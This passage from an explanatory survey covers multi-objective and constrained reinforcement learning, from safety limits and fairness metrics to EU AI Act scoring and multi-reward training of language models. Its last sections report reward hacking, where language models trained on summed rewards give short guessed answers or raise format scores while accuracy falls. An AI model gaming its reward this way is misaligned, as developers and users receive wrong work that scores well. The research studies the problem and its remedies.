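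Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter training on one of these tasks, including one in which the agent could see its budget, as in Sauté RL. None brought the worst tenth under the limit. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped achieving anything and still had very bad runs.

The same researchers had more success with simulated walking and running robots that had to obey a speed limit. On three of four tasks, their method kept the worst tenth of every trained agent's runs within the limit, and simpler methods also worked on some tasks. They suggest that this kind of control is possible when a robot can often succeed safely. On one navigation task, by contrast, only 7 percent of runs were safe.

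By that account, No Killing is a favourable case because the agent can farm instead of hunting, and agents that almost never killed still earned 84 percent of the unrestricted return. A per-run rule could do much worse in a task where nearly every successful run involves some harm. Tetteh and Fleming warn that they cannot separate this explanation from other differences between navigation and locomotion.

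### Counting after training

An agent trained on a per-run rule must also keep receiving the reward signal after training ends, unlike an ordinary agent with a fixed policy. It acts on its running totals, and without rewards it cannot detect whether it has reached its limit. Vamplew and Foale (2026) make this point in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*.

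In a video game, the program that counts kills during training can keep counting afterward. Supplying a robot with its measurements after training may be harder, because developers often train robots with motion-capture cameras or other sensors that will be missing where the robots work. The sensors may also break. The robot could then still see its surroundings but would no longer receive the measurements.

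Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate the missing rewards, and they show with a small example that this can change the best policy. An agent's first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. On its second step, it chooses between the same two vectors, and its utility for the run is the lower of its two totals. If it knows which vector it received first, it can choose the other and always finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4.

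A reward model can only give the average reward for the first step, (2, 2). The agent then has to guess, so it finishes with (4, 4) half the time and with (8, 0) or (0, 8) otherwise, for an average utility of 2. If another route guarantees (3, 3), the agent should now take that route. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the reward model during training whenever the real signal will be unavailable later, so that the agent learns a policy suited to the information it will have.

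### Days, months and years

Singh and colleagues still recommend constraining the average, which is simpler, when low use in one run makes up for high use in another, as with a power or bandwidth budget.

A per-run limit also depends on where a run begins and ends. Craftax games have a clear end, but a delivery robot's run could be a trip, a day or a year, and one violation per trip is a much looser limit than one per year. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that several periods can matter at once. In their example, a large dose of a toxic substance may injure a worker the same day, while smaller doses do damage over a month or over years.

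The simulation has three workers who share three tasks over a 30-day month. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. With the most skilled worker on the most toxic task, the expected dose is 70 × 0.25 = 17.5 a day. That is below the daily threshold of 25, but it adds up to 525 over the month, above the monthly threshold of 400. If the second worker takes over for some days, the first worker's monthly total falls, but the second worker's expected dose on each of those days is 70 × 0.4 = 28, which exceeds the daily threshold.

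Mertens and colleagues trained agents to plan the schedule with utility applied to each day, each month or the long-run average. The daily version kept workers on tasks that suited their skills. The monthly version rotated them and kept all three near 400, though some days exceeded the daily threshold. The long-run version protected the two skilled workers by exposing the third to more harm. A fourth version, which multiplied all three utilities, gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often.

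The example shows clearly that a schedule can satisfy one period and fail another. The experiment is weaker evidence that the choice of period caused the different schedules, because each version used a different learning algorithm. In the study's monthly formula, a worker exactly at the threshold scores 0.5, one far below it almost 1 and one far above it almost 0. Three workers at the threshold therefore score 1.5 together. Giving the least skilled worker the worst task every day scores almost 2, because the other two are then well protected, far below the threshold. The monthly version should therefore have sacrificed the least skilled worker too, and it probably produced a more even schedule because it failed to find the best score. A utility function that adds up the workers' scores permits this sacrifice over any period.

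Mertens and colleagues write that no existing method optimises for several timescales together. An earlier method, from *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, June 2026), partly does this by applying one utility function to each run and another to the averages. The vector itself can also include daily effects. One component can count the days on which a worker exceeds the daily threshold. That count adds up over the month like any other reward, and a manager can set a limit on it.

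## European trustworthiness requirements: which can be measured

Counting kills in a game or days above a toxic threshold requires a decision about what to count, which ethics guidelines usually leave open. The European Commission's expert group published the guidelines behind the 2021 proposal in 2019. They describe seven requirements for trustworthy AI in words, so a designer who wants them in a value vector has to find a number for each. Mannion and colleagues discuss measures mainly for safety and fairness. The table lists one possible number for every requirement.

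| Requirement | Possible number | What it describes | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Share of stop commands that take effect | The agent and its controls | Whether a supervisor would notice a problem |
| Technical robustness and safety | Incidents per 1,000 runs | The agent | Hazards that the tests leave out |
| Privacy and data governance | Share of private records a tester can extract | The agent | Whether the developer collected the records lawfully |
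| Transparency | Share of conversations in which the agent admits to being an AI | The agent | Whether its explanations are true |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Benefit to each group of people | The agent | Inequality within a group |
| Environmental and societal well-being | Energy used per task | The agent and its hardware | Effects on jobs or democracy |
| Accountability | Days from a complaint to a remedy | The organisation | Whether the remedy was adequate |

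Most of these requirements combine several demands. For example, a tester can measure how much private data an agent leaks, but data governance also covers how the company collects and stores its data, which no test of the agent would reveal.

### Human oversight and accountability

Suppose two companies run the same power-plant controller. One has an operator watching it around the clock, and the other checks on it once a week. Both controllers obey every test command to stop, so both score 100 percent, but only the first company could intervene in time. A better measure would be how long a person takes to intervene after a staged fault begins. That time depends on alarms, staffing and training as much as on the agent.

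Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) had the same difficulty when they turned the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, into tests for language models in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They have no test for the Act's principle of human oversight because they concluded that it places no technical requirement on the model itself.

They have no test for corrigibility either, because they found no clear technical definition or benchmark. In AI research the word usually means that an agent accepts correction, but the passage they cite from the Act is about how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. A bank can reconsider a loan that an agent refused, but nobody can reverse a fatal dose of medicine. That difference comes from the task, so even a perfectly obedient agent could do badly on a measure of how easily outcomes can be reversed.

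Accountability is even harder to measure. Guldimann and colleagues note that the Act names it as a seventh principle without defining it. A figure such as the number of days from a complaint to a remedy describes the company, and it could help a buyer choose between suppliers. It is no use in training, because nothing the agent does can change it. Every policy from the same company would have the same figure, so it could not affect how they rank.

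A value vector can still help with accountability by providing a record of decisions. Mannion and colleagues point out that an agent with a single reward can explain a choice only by reporting that it had the highest expected reward. An agent with a vector can report the expected result on each objective and show how the utility function led to the choice. An investigator might then see that a controller accepted a higher risk of an incident to save 2,000 dollars in fuel. Deciding who is liable would still require a law or a contract.

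### Recording events as 0 or 1

Some requirements concern whether an event happened, which Mannion and colleagues would record with the 0-or-1 signals from the first section. Their example is a self-driving car that hits street furniture. The penalty could be 10, 100 or a million points. The task doesn't determine the number, but the choice affects what the agent learns. Under their proposal, the reward vector records only whether a collision happened, and the utility function specifies how bad it is.

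In the truck study, the vector would then count arrivals and collisions, and the amounts in euros would move to the utility function:

$$u = 4.41 \times \text{arrivals} - 1000 \times \text{collisions} - \text{driver cost} - \text{energy cost}$$

These amounts give the same ranking of policies as before. But if an insurer raised the owner's share of the damage to 5,000 euros, an engineer could rank the tested policies again without new test runs. Somebody still has to choose the 1,000, but it is now easier to find and change.

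Someone also has to choose the events. Mannion and colleagues suggest that a program could find candidates by looking for situations that differ sharply from what the agent has met before. But an unusual situation can be harmless, such as a truck passing a hot-air balloon for the first time, and speeding past a school is harmful even if it happens every day. When a quantity varies gradually, the designer also has to pick a threshold. The air-taxi studies count two aircraft 149 metres apart as an event, but not two aircraft 151 metres apart.

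A 0 or 1 also cannot record severity, since hitting a litter bin and hitting a child both count as 1. A designer could use separate components for damage, injury and death, but the component for deaths would be zero in almost every test.

Timing and duration can also distort the count. Mannion and colleagues describe the components as discounted probabilities of events. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 300 steps into a run counts for about 5 percent as much as an immediate one, although it does the same damage. A truck that scrapes along a barrier for five steps may register five collisions unless the designer defines when one collision ends.

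### Fairness between groups

For fairness, the vector can have one component for each group of people affected. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026), an agent plans a public transport line, and each component is the percentage of one group's travel demand that the line serves. These components all have the same unit, so a planner can compare them directly, unlike dollars and decibels. This allows a stricter rule than Pareto dominance.

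Suppose one line serves 8 percent of the first group's demand and none of the second's, and another line serves 5 and 3 percent. Neither (8, 0) nor (5, 3) dominates the other in the ordinary sense. Lorenz dominance compares them after two further steps. It sorts each vector from the lowest benefit to the highest, and then takes running totals:

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \left(v_{(1)},\; v_{(1)} + v_{(2)},\; \dots,\; v_{(1)} + \dots + v_{(n)}\right)$$

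Here $v_{(1)}$ is the benefit to the worst-off group, $v_{(2)}$ the benefit to the next, and so on. One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals dominate the other's in the ordinary sense. The first line, (8, 0), has running totals (0, 8), and the second, (5, 3), has running totals (3, 8). Both lines give the same total benefit, but the second gives more to the worst-off group, so (5, 3) Lorenz-dominates (8, 0).

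Economists use the same idea to compare income distributions. It follows the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one makes a distribution fairer, as long as the two do not swap places. For example, moving 3 points from the first group to the second turns (8, 0) into the fairer (5, 3).

Lorenz dominance still leaves some pairs unranked. The vector (3, 4) has running totals of (3, 7), which neither dominate (0, 8) nor are dominated by it. The line that gives one group nothing therefore stays on the list because its total is one point higher. To choose between the two, a planner needs a utility function, and Mannion and colleagues suggested one for fairness in 2021. A generalised Gini welfare function is a weighted sum of the sorted benefits, with the largest weight on the worst-off group. For two groups, it is

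$$W = w_1 v_{(1)} + w_2 v_{(2)} = (w_1 - w_2)\,L_1 + w_2\,L_2, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > 0$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the running totals. Both are multiplied by positive numbers, so a vector that Lorenz-dominates another has higher welfare under any such weights. Between (3, 4) and (8, 0) the weights matter, and (3, 4) wins if $w_1$ is more than a third larger than $w_2$.

Michailidis and colleagues also let a planner relax the rule. They replace $L(\mathbf{v})$ with a blend of the sorted vector $\sigma(\mathbf{v})$ and the running totals:

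$$\lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}) + (1 - \lambda)\,L(\mathbf{v})$$

This is ordinary Lorenz dominance when $\lambda$ is 0, and it only sorts the values when $\lambda$ is 1. The blend for (6, 3) is $(3,\, 9 - 3\lambda)$ and the blend for (8, 0) is always (0, 8), so (6, 3) dominates as long as $\lambda$ is at most one third. Above that, neither option dominates, so the planner would see both.

All of these rules treat the groups as interchangeable, so they rate (5, 3) and (3, 5) as equally good, even if the first group is rich and the second is poor. A city that wants to favour its poorer districts has to attach weights to particular groups.

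### A transport line for Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues divided Xi'an into 841 square cells and Amsterdam into 1,645. They sorted the cells by average house price into 2 to 10 groups of equal size. The agent draws a line by moving from cell to cell, for 20 steps in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam. At each step, it receives the additional percentage of each group's demand that the line now serves. The demand figures for Xi'an come from a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. For Amsterdam, the researchers estimated demand with a formula based on population and distance.

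They compared their method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), with the earlier Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN). Both train a single network that takes a target vector as input and learns by imitating the best runs so far. PCN favours runs near the Pareto front, while LCN favours runs near the Lorenz front, which is usually much smaller.

The table gives results for Xi'an, averaged over five training runs and rescaled so that higher is better. Sen welfare is the total benefit multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Hypervolume is the same measure as in the truck section.

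| Groups | Sen welfare, PCN | Sen welfare, LCN | Hypervolume, PCN | Hypervolume, LCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

LCN's lead in Sen welfare is unsurprising, because Sen welfare favours even distributions, as LCN does. For two groups, Sen welfare is 1.5 times the lower benefit plus 0.5 times the higher one, which is a generalised Gini function. It is 4 for (8, 0) and 7 for (5, 3), although both total 8.

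The hypervolume results are more informative, because hypervolume does not reward fairness. PCN was better with up to four groups and LCN with five or more. As the number of groups grows, fewer runs dominate each other, so PCN has to imitate a larger and more varied collection. With ten groups, PCN had more than 60 policies and LCN had fewer than ten, and a shorter list is also easier for a city council to discuss.

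A third method, the one from Alegre and colleagues that the truck study adapted, did poorly in Xi'an, with a Sen welfare between 0.20 and 0.26, but it had little time to learn. All the methods trained for at most 30,000 steps, or about 1,500 complete lines in Xi'an, whereas earlier experiments with this method on larger problems ran for more than 200,000 steps.

The vector contains only the benefits to the groups, not construction costs or journey times. It also doesn't show differences within a group. If a line serves one neighbourhood well, the vector counts this as a benefit to the whole price group, including neighbourhoods on the other side of the city with no station.

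### Making a finished agent fairer

LCN builds fairness into training. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tried to add it afterwards, to agents that had learned only to maximise the total. They leave the original agent unchanged and train a second, smaller network on recordings of its behaviour. This network estimates how much each action would add to a generalised Gini welfare function. In the theoretical version of the method, the new probability of action $a$ is

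$$\pi'(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\,\exp\left(Q(a)/\beta\right)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the original probability, $Q(a)$ is the fairness score and $\beta$ controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the original agent picks one action 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, their fairness scores are 0 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The new probabilities are about 55 and 45 percent.

The second network also needs the running totals, because the next unit should go to the group that has received less so far. If two groups have received (10, 2), for example, it should go to the second. The agent must therefore keep receiving its reward vector after training, as with the per-run rules in the survival game.

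In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents kept the two populations more balanced than both the original agents and agents trained for fairness from the start. The results were much weaker in a game with four crops that regrow at different rates. The table shows the agents trained with PPO, the method from the truck study.

| Agent | Total reward | Best-off crop | Worst-off crop |
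|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 700 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted after training | 804 | 724 | 0.03 |
| Trained for fairness | 483 | 203 | 52 |

The adjustment raised the total by 104 points, but the best-off crop still supplied 90 percent of it and the worst-off crop almost nothing. Siddique and colleagues describe the adjusted agents as both fair and efficient, though "efficient" fits these figures better than "fair". This may be because the formula multiplies the original probabilities, so an action that the original agent almost never takes will usually stay rare. Agents trained for fairness with another learning method, A2C, also left the worst-off crop with nothing.

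The paper is also inconsistent about what it optimises. Siddique and colleagues argue that fairness requires SER, which applies the welfare function to average benefits, and they criticise earlier work by Fan and colleagues for using ESR. But they base the second network's training on a theorem about the average welfare of individual runs, which is ESR.

With a Gini function, the choice between SER and ESR can reverse a ranking. Suppose one policy produces (9, 0) in half its runs and (0, 9) in the rest, and another always produces (4, 4). With a weight of 2/3 on the lower value and 1/3 on the higher, the first policy scores 4.5 under SER and 3 under ESR, while the second scores 4 under both. Mannion and colleagues recommend SER for fairness, using the example of a government that funds different sectors through a series of decisions, so that a sector that loses out one year can gain the next.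 ESR seems better for a one-time decision such as where a city builds a metro line, because the residents it bypasses gain nothing from another run that would have served them.

### Turning the AI Act into scores

Guldimann and colleagues started from the text of the AI Act, whereas the studies of fairness start from quantities that a simulator can count. They translated the Act's demands on high-risk systems and general-purpose models into technical requirements and matched these to existing benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1 (best). They averaged the scores for each of five principles, leaving out human oversight. In their published results, the overall score equals the plain average of those five averages. The table shows five of the twelve models they tested in 2024.

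| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy | Transparency | Fairness | Well-being | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

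On these rounded scores, GPT-4 Turbo dominates every other model except Claude 3 Opus, which scores 0.01 higher on well-being. That margin is doubtful because the researchers could not run all the well-being benchmarks on Claude. If the five scores were independent, dominance would rank only one pair of models in 16. It ranks far more pairs here, partly because privacy and well-being scores hardly vary between models.

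Those two scores also inflate the overall figure. They contribute about 0.40 to GPT-4 Turbo's 0.84, and almost as much to every other model's total. The average hides differences between models too. Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B both score 0.72 overall, although Mistral scores 0.10 lower on robustness and safety.

Every model got full marks for protecting personal data because the test is weak. Guldimann and colleagues explain that current benchmarks could not detect memorised data in any of the models. INSAIT, one of the institutes behind the project, described both copyright and user privacy as difficult to benchmark. All the models scored 0 on traceability, because the Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text and none of them came with a built-in watermark.

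Besides oversight and corrigibility, Guldimann and colleagues could not score explainability, because they knew of no rigorous way to measure whether a language model's explanation of its answer is adequate. They had tests for the suitability of training data but could not run them without access to the data. For interpretability, they used a substitute test of whether a model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. This helps a user decide when to trust an answer but does not show how the model reached that answer.

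Their transparency score has a different problem. The Act requires developers to document what a model can do, but Guldimann and colleagues cover this duty with tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding. Scores on these tests depend on the model's ability, so a strong model scores well even if its developer publishes nothing. Another of their transparency tests fits the law better. It consists of 74 questions about whether the model is human, and the score is the share that the model answers correctly. This is an event-based component of the kind Mannion and colleagues proposed.

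The researchers present the suite as a tool for self-assessment, not as a legal audit. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, a news report on the project, also calls the framework unofficial. A developer can't tell from a fairness score of 0.68 whether a model complies, because nobody has set a pass mark.

By March 2026, the COMPL-AI project was replacing its benchmarks. Its code repository, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), lists 27, nine of which measure capabilities such as mathematics and programming. None of the 27 covers human oversight, privacy, copyright, traceability or energy use. The maintainers warn against comparing new scores with old ones, even on the same benchmark, because they have changed how some of the tests work. LatticeFlow AI's public leaderboard is dated December 2024, so its results are of little use for judging current models.

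A newer test by the non-profit Aithos counts violations instead. Mitchell (2026) reports in *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* that Aithos tested twelve models in ten scenarios drawn from the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The scenarios included unlawful manipulation and psychological profiling. All twelve models failed core checks, and some broke the law in up to 93 percent of the scenarios. Ten single runs cannot produce a rate of 93 percent, so Aithos presumably ran each scenario several times or in several versions. A violation rate is easier to interpret than a fairness score of 0.68, but it depends on which scenarios the testers chose and does not measure how often models break the law in everyday use.

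### The Act's duties in 2026

Many of the duties that COMPL-AI translates do not apply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's July summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendments, now in force, postpone the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. These obligations include the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

Developers of general-purpose models also have a code of practice, which turns their obligations under the Act into specific measures. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) lists the code's subjects as transparency, copyright, systemic risk assessment, safety testing, incident reporting and governance. An auditor could check incident reporting and governance by examining a company's records, but not by testing its model.

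The Digital Omnibus also affects how developers can measure fairness. To calculate the benefit to each group, a developer has to know who belongs to it, which can mean processing sensitive personal data. Orrick notes that the amendments extend the legal basis under the GDPR for some of the processing needed to detect bias.

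## Language models trained on several rewards

COMPL-AI and Aithos score language models after training. Developers can also use separate scores during training to teach a model to be helpful, harmless, correct or brief. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argued in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that separate scores suit a model whose users have differing values. A single reward fixes in advance how much each value counts, and it may reflect only the average preference and neglect minority views. With a reward vector, each value can have its own component, and a user can choose a trade-off between them while the model is running.

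Vamplew and colleagues also named two obstacles. Most multi-objective methods are efficient only with two to four objectives, while one well-known theory of human values lists ten. Developers also need people's ratings on each objective. Even PRISM, a dataset Vamplew and colleagues call a major step forward, is entirely in English and comes from online workers.

### How an answer gets its scores

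Some scores come from simple rules. A program can give a maths answer 1 point if it matches the known solution, and another if the response stays under 4,000 tokens. No such rule exists for helpfulness, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, on pairs of answers that people have compared. It learns scores $r$ such that

$$P(\text{people prefer answer 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

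If two answers score 2 and 1, people should prefer the first about 73 percent of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score would not change that percentage. Developers can train a harm score in the same way by asking which of two answers is more harmful.

Many developers train models on these scores with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Unlike PPO, the method in the truck study, GRPO needs no critic.

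### Normalising before or after adding

People who train a model on several rewards usually add them up and then normalise the sum. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA showed that this loses information. The table gives the advantages for groups of two answers, each scored 0 or 1 for correctness and for brevity.

| First answer (correct, short) | Second answer (correct, short) | Advantages if added first | Advantages if normalised first |
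|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The summed rewards are 0 and 1 in the first group and 0 and 2 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the model gets the same signal from an answer that met one objective as from an answer that met both. GDPO normalises each reward first and then adds the results:

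$$A = w_1\,\frac{r_1 - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + \dots + w_n\,\frac{r_n - \text{mean}(r_n)}{\text{std}(r_n)}$$

The last step normalises $A$ over the whole batch of questions, which stops the signal from growing as developers add rewards. Training sometimes failed without this step.

GDPO does not help with the third group, where one answer is correct but too long and the other is short but wrong. The two normalised rewards are non-zero, but each is the exact negative of the other, so with equal weights they sum to zero. The same happens in a similar group of three, with correctness scores of (1, 1, 0) and brevity scores of (0, 0, 1), although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages there.

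Normalising also weights the objectives against each other, as rescaling did for the power stations. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short, and the only long answer is correct. That answer and a short, wrong one both have rewards that add up to 1. Under GDPO, before the batch step, the long answer gains 0.97 for being correct and loses 3.75 for its length, for a total of −2.78. The short, wrong answer scores higher, at −0.72. Once nearly all answers are short, GDPO penalises the last few long ones heavily, even if they are correct.

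*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already normalised each reward separately, because otherwise the reward that varies most dominates the sum. If two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are simply added, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. If each is normalised first, both correlations are 0.71.

In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. With plain GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, used as a separate judge, preferred this model's output to the untrained model's 35.6 percent of the time. When each score was normalised separately during training, the figure was 68.8 percent.

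### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen models to call external tools in a required format. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7 percent with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This variant distinguishes the first two groups in the table, but the model trained with it never learned the format.

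They then trained three models on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across these models and five benchmarks, GDPO dominated GRPO on accuracy and length in 11 of 15 cases, and GRPO never dominated GDPO. But shortening DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers reduced its accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Before this training, it solved 55.4 percent of problems and exceeded the length limit on 85.6 percent of its answers. After GDPO, it solved 53.1 percent and almost never exceeded the limit.

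Reducing the weight on length to three-quarters or half of the weight on correctness hardly changed the share of over-long answers, which rose clearly only at a quarter. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that being brief is easier, so a model can learn it much sooner than it can learn to solve competition problems.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this rule, the model trained with GDPO solved 57.7 percent of the AIME problems, and 12.3 percent of its answers were too long. It dominated the untrained model on all five benchmarks.

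In a programming task, a third reward went to any program that ran without an error, even if its output was wrong. Adding it to GDPO reduced compile and runtime failures on all four benchmarks, from 13.2 to 2.5 percent on CodeContests. However, the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues did not make this reward conditional on passing the tests.

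### Harm as a limit

A developer may not want helpfulness to make up for harm at any price. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, therefore trained separate models of helpfulness and harm, and maximised the first while keeping the average of the second below a limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added a margin for error and a final test. During training, the model must satisfy

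$$\text{mean}(C) + K \cdot \text{std}(C) \le \tau$$

where $C$ is the harm score, $\tau$ is the limit and $K$ sets the margin. Afterwards, the method scores the model's answers to prompts that it has held back. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average harm is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. Suppose 4,000 test answers have a standard deviation of 2 and the limit is zero. At 90 percent confidence the bound is 0.04 above the measured average, so a model averaging −0.05 passes and one averaging −0.03 fails.

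In 30 trials with a small model, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. The target was a failure rate of at most 10 percent, and 30 trials without a failure are just enough to support that at 95 percent confidence. In another experiment, with five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues ran each test only once, however. They also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29.

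The guarantee applies to the learned harm score, whose zero point is arbitrary. Safe RLHF set the zero point by training its harm model to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Chittepu and colleagues left out this step, so zero need not mark the boundary between harmful and harmless, and a limit of −9 is hard to interpret. The limit also applies to an average, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one, as in the survival game.

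*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and harm while the model generates text, so a developer could adjust the trade-off without retraining.

### Weights that users set

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, let the user set the trade-off with an instruction at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, their method, MAESTRO, draws different weights for each prompt and scores the answer by the matching weighted sum of rewards. One model learns many trade-offs, as with the truck agent. MAESTRO also keeps shifting training towards the weights under which the model currently scores worst.

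A trained Llama-2 model was asked which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, bears and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice on local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Hunting is a legal hobby in many places, so the refusal shows how far "harmless", which here means whatever the reward model scores highly, can depart from the word's ordinary meaning.

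Training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models, one for each set of weights in the test. Rewarded Soups, an older approach that trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants, took 18.53 hours. With the weights on which each method did worst, MAESTRO scored 0.76 on the harmless–helpful task and Rewarded Soups scored 0.29. MAESTRO's advantage was smaller on summaries, where two other methods had higher average scores.

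These weights give users the control that Vamplew and colleagues wanted, but a user can also set the weight on harmlessness to zero. A provider could instead impose a limit on harm and let users weight the other objectives.

Users may also want objectives that the model wasn't trained for. *MATO* (2026) takes objectives in plain words, such as "use concise language", together with the user's weights. Earlier methods for steering an already trained model needed a trained reward model for each preference, which takes a lot of resources when preferences keep changing.

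### When an extra reward makes the model worse

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts (percent) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 |
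| Plain sum | 22.0 | 9 |
| Each reward normalised first (MO-GRPO) | 21.7 | 9 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 22.2 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1 | 175 |

When trained on the plain sum of the rewards, the model stopped working the problems out and guessed. A smaller model trained this way was asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. It simply answered 1, but the correct answer is 4.

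Guessing can score higher than working out the answer, even if the model is good at maths. Suppose a guess is always short and is right 10 percent of the time, while a worked solution is right 91 percent of the time but short only 10 percent of the time. The guess scores 1.1 points on average and the worked solution 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting like this one, a model trained with GRPO ends up guessing regardless of how it behaved at the start. Adding the two rewards gives a short, wrong answer the same score as a long, correct one, so the model can maximise its reward without doing what its developer wants.

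A small weight on brevity does not reliably prevent this, because normalising the sum can cancel the weight. If a group has two wrong answers, only one of them brief, and brevity has a weight of 0.1, the sums are 0 and 0.1. These normalise to −0.71 and 0.71, the same values as with a weight of 1. GDPO avoids this cancellation by applying its weights after normalising each reward.

The rule in the last row gives a wrong answer 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. Liu and colleagues' conditional reward is the same apart from a factor of two, which normalisation removes. When Li and colleagues gave long correct answers no credit instead of half, the model again shrank its answers to 9 tokens.

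The rule needs one objective that clearly comes first. To find it, Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the reward that changes the model least. In every test, that reward was correctness. They acknowledge that a small change does not prove that a reward matches what people want. They also leave open what to do when several objectives are equally important, as helpfulness and harmlessness may be for users with differing values.

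### More scores, more targets

Proponents of separate scores argue that a single score leaves too much out. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends splitting a complex goal into explicit parts so that a model has fewer opportunities to exploit shallow features. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image-generation models trained on one automatically checked reward often left out the background, and proposes training on several rewards as a remedy.

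Extra scores for language models have often become targets themselves. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent trained on a weighted sum of five rewards improved until around step 1,302, after which its behaviour scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change within five steps. The model's total reward for correctness, format and length rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while its accuracy fell from 25.8 to 9.0 percent.

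The next table shows average scores out of 100 on three maths benchmarks for another Qwen3-4B model. Yuan and colleagues' own method, AMRP, raises the weight of any reward that lags, fluctuates or stops improving.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Plain sum | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GDPO | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
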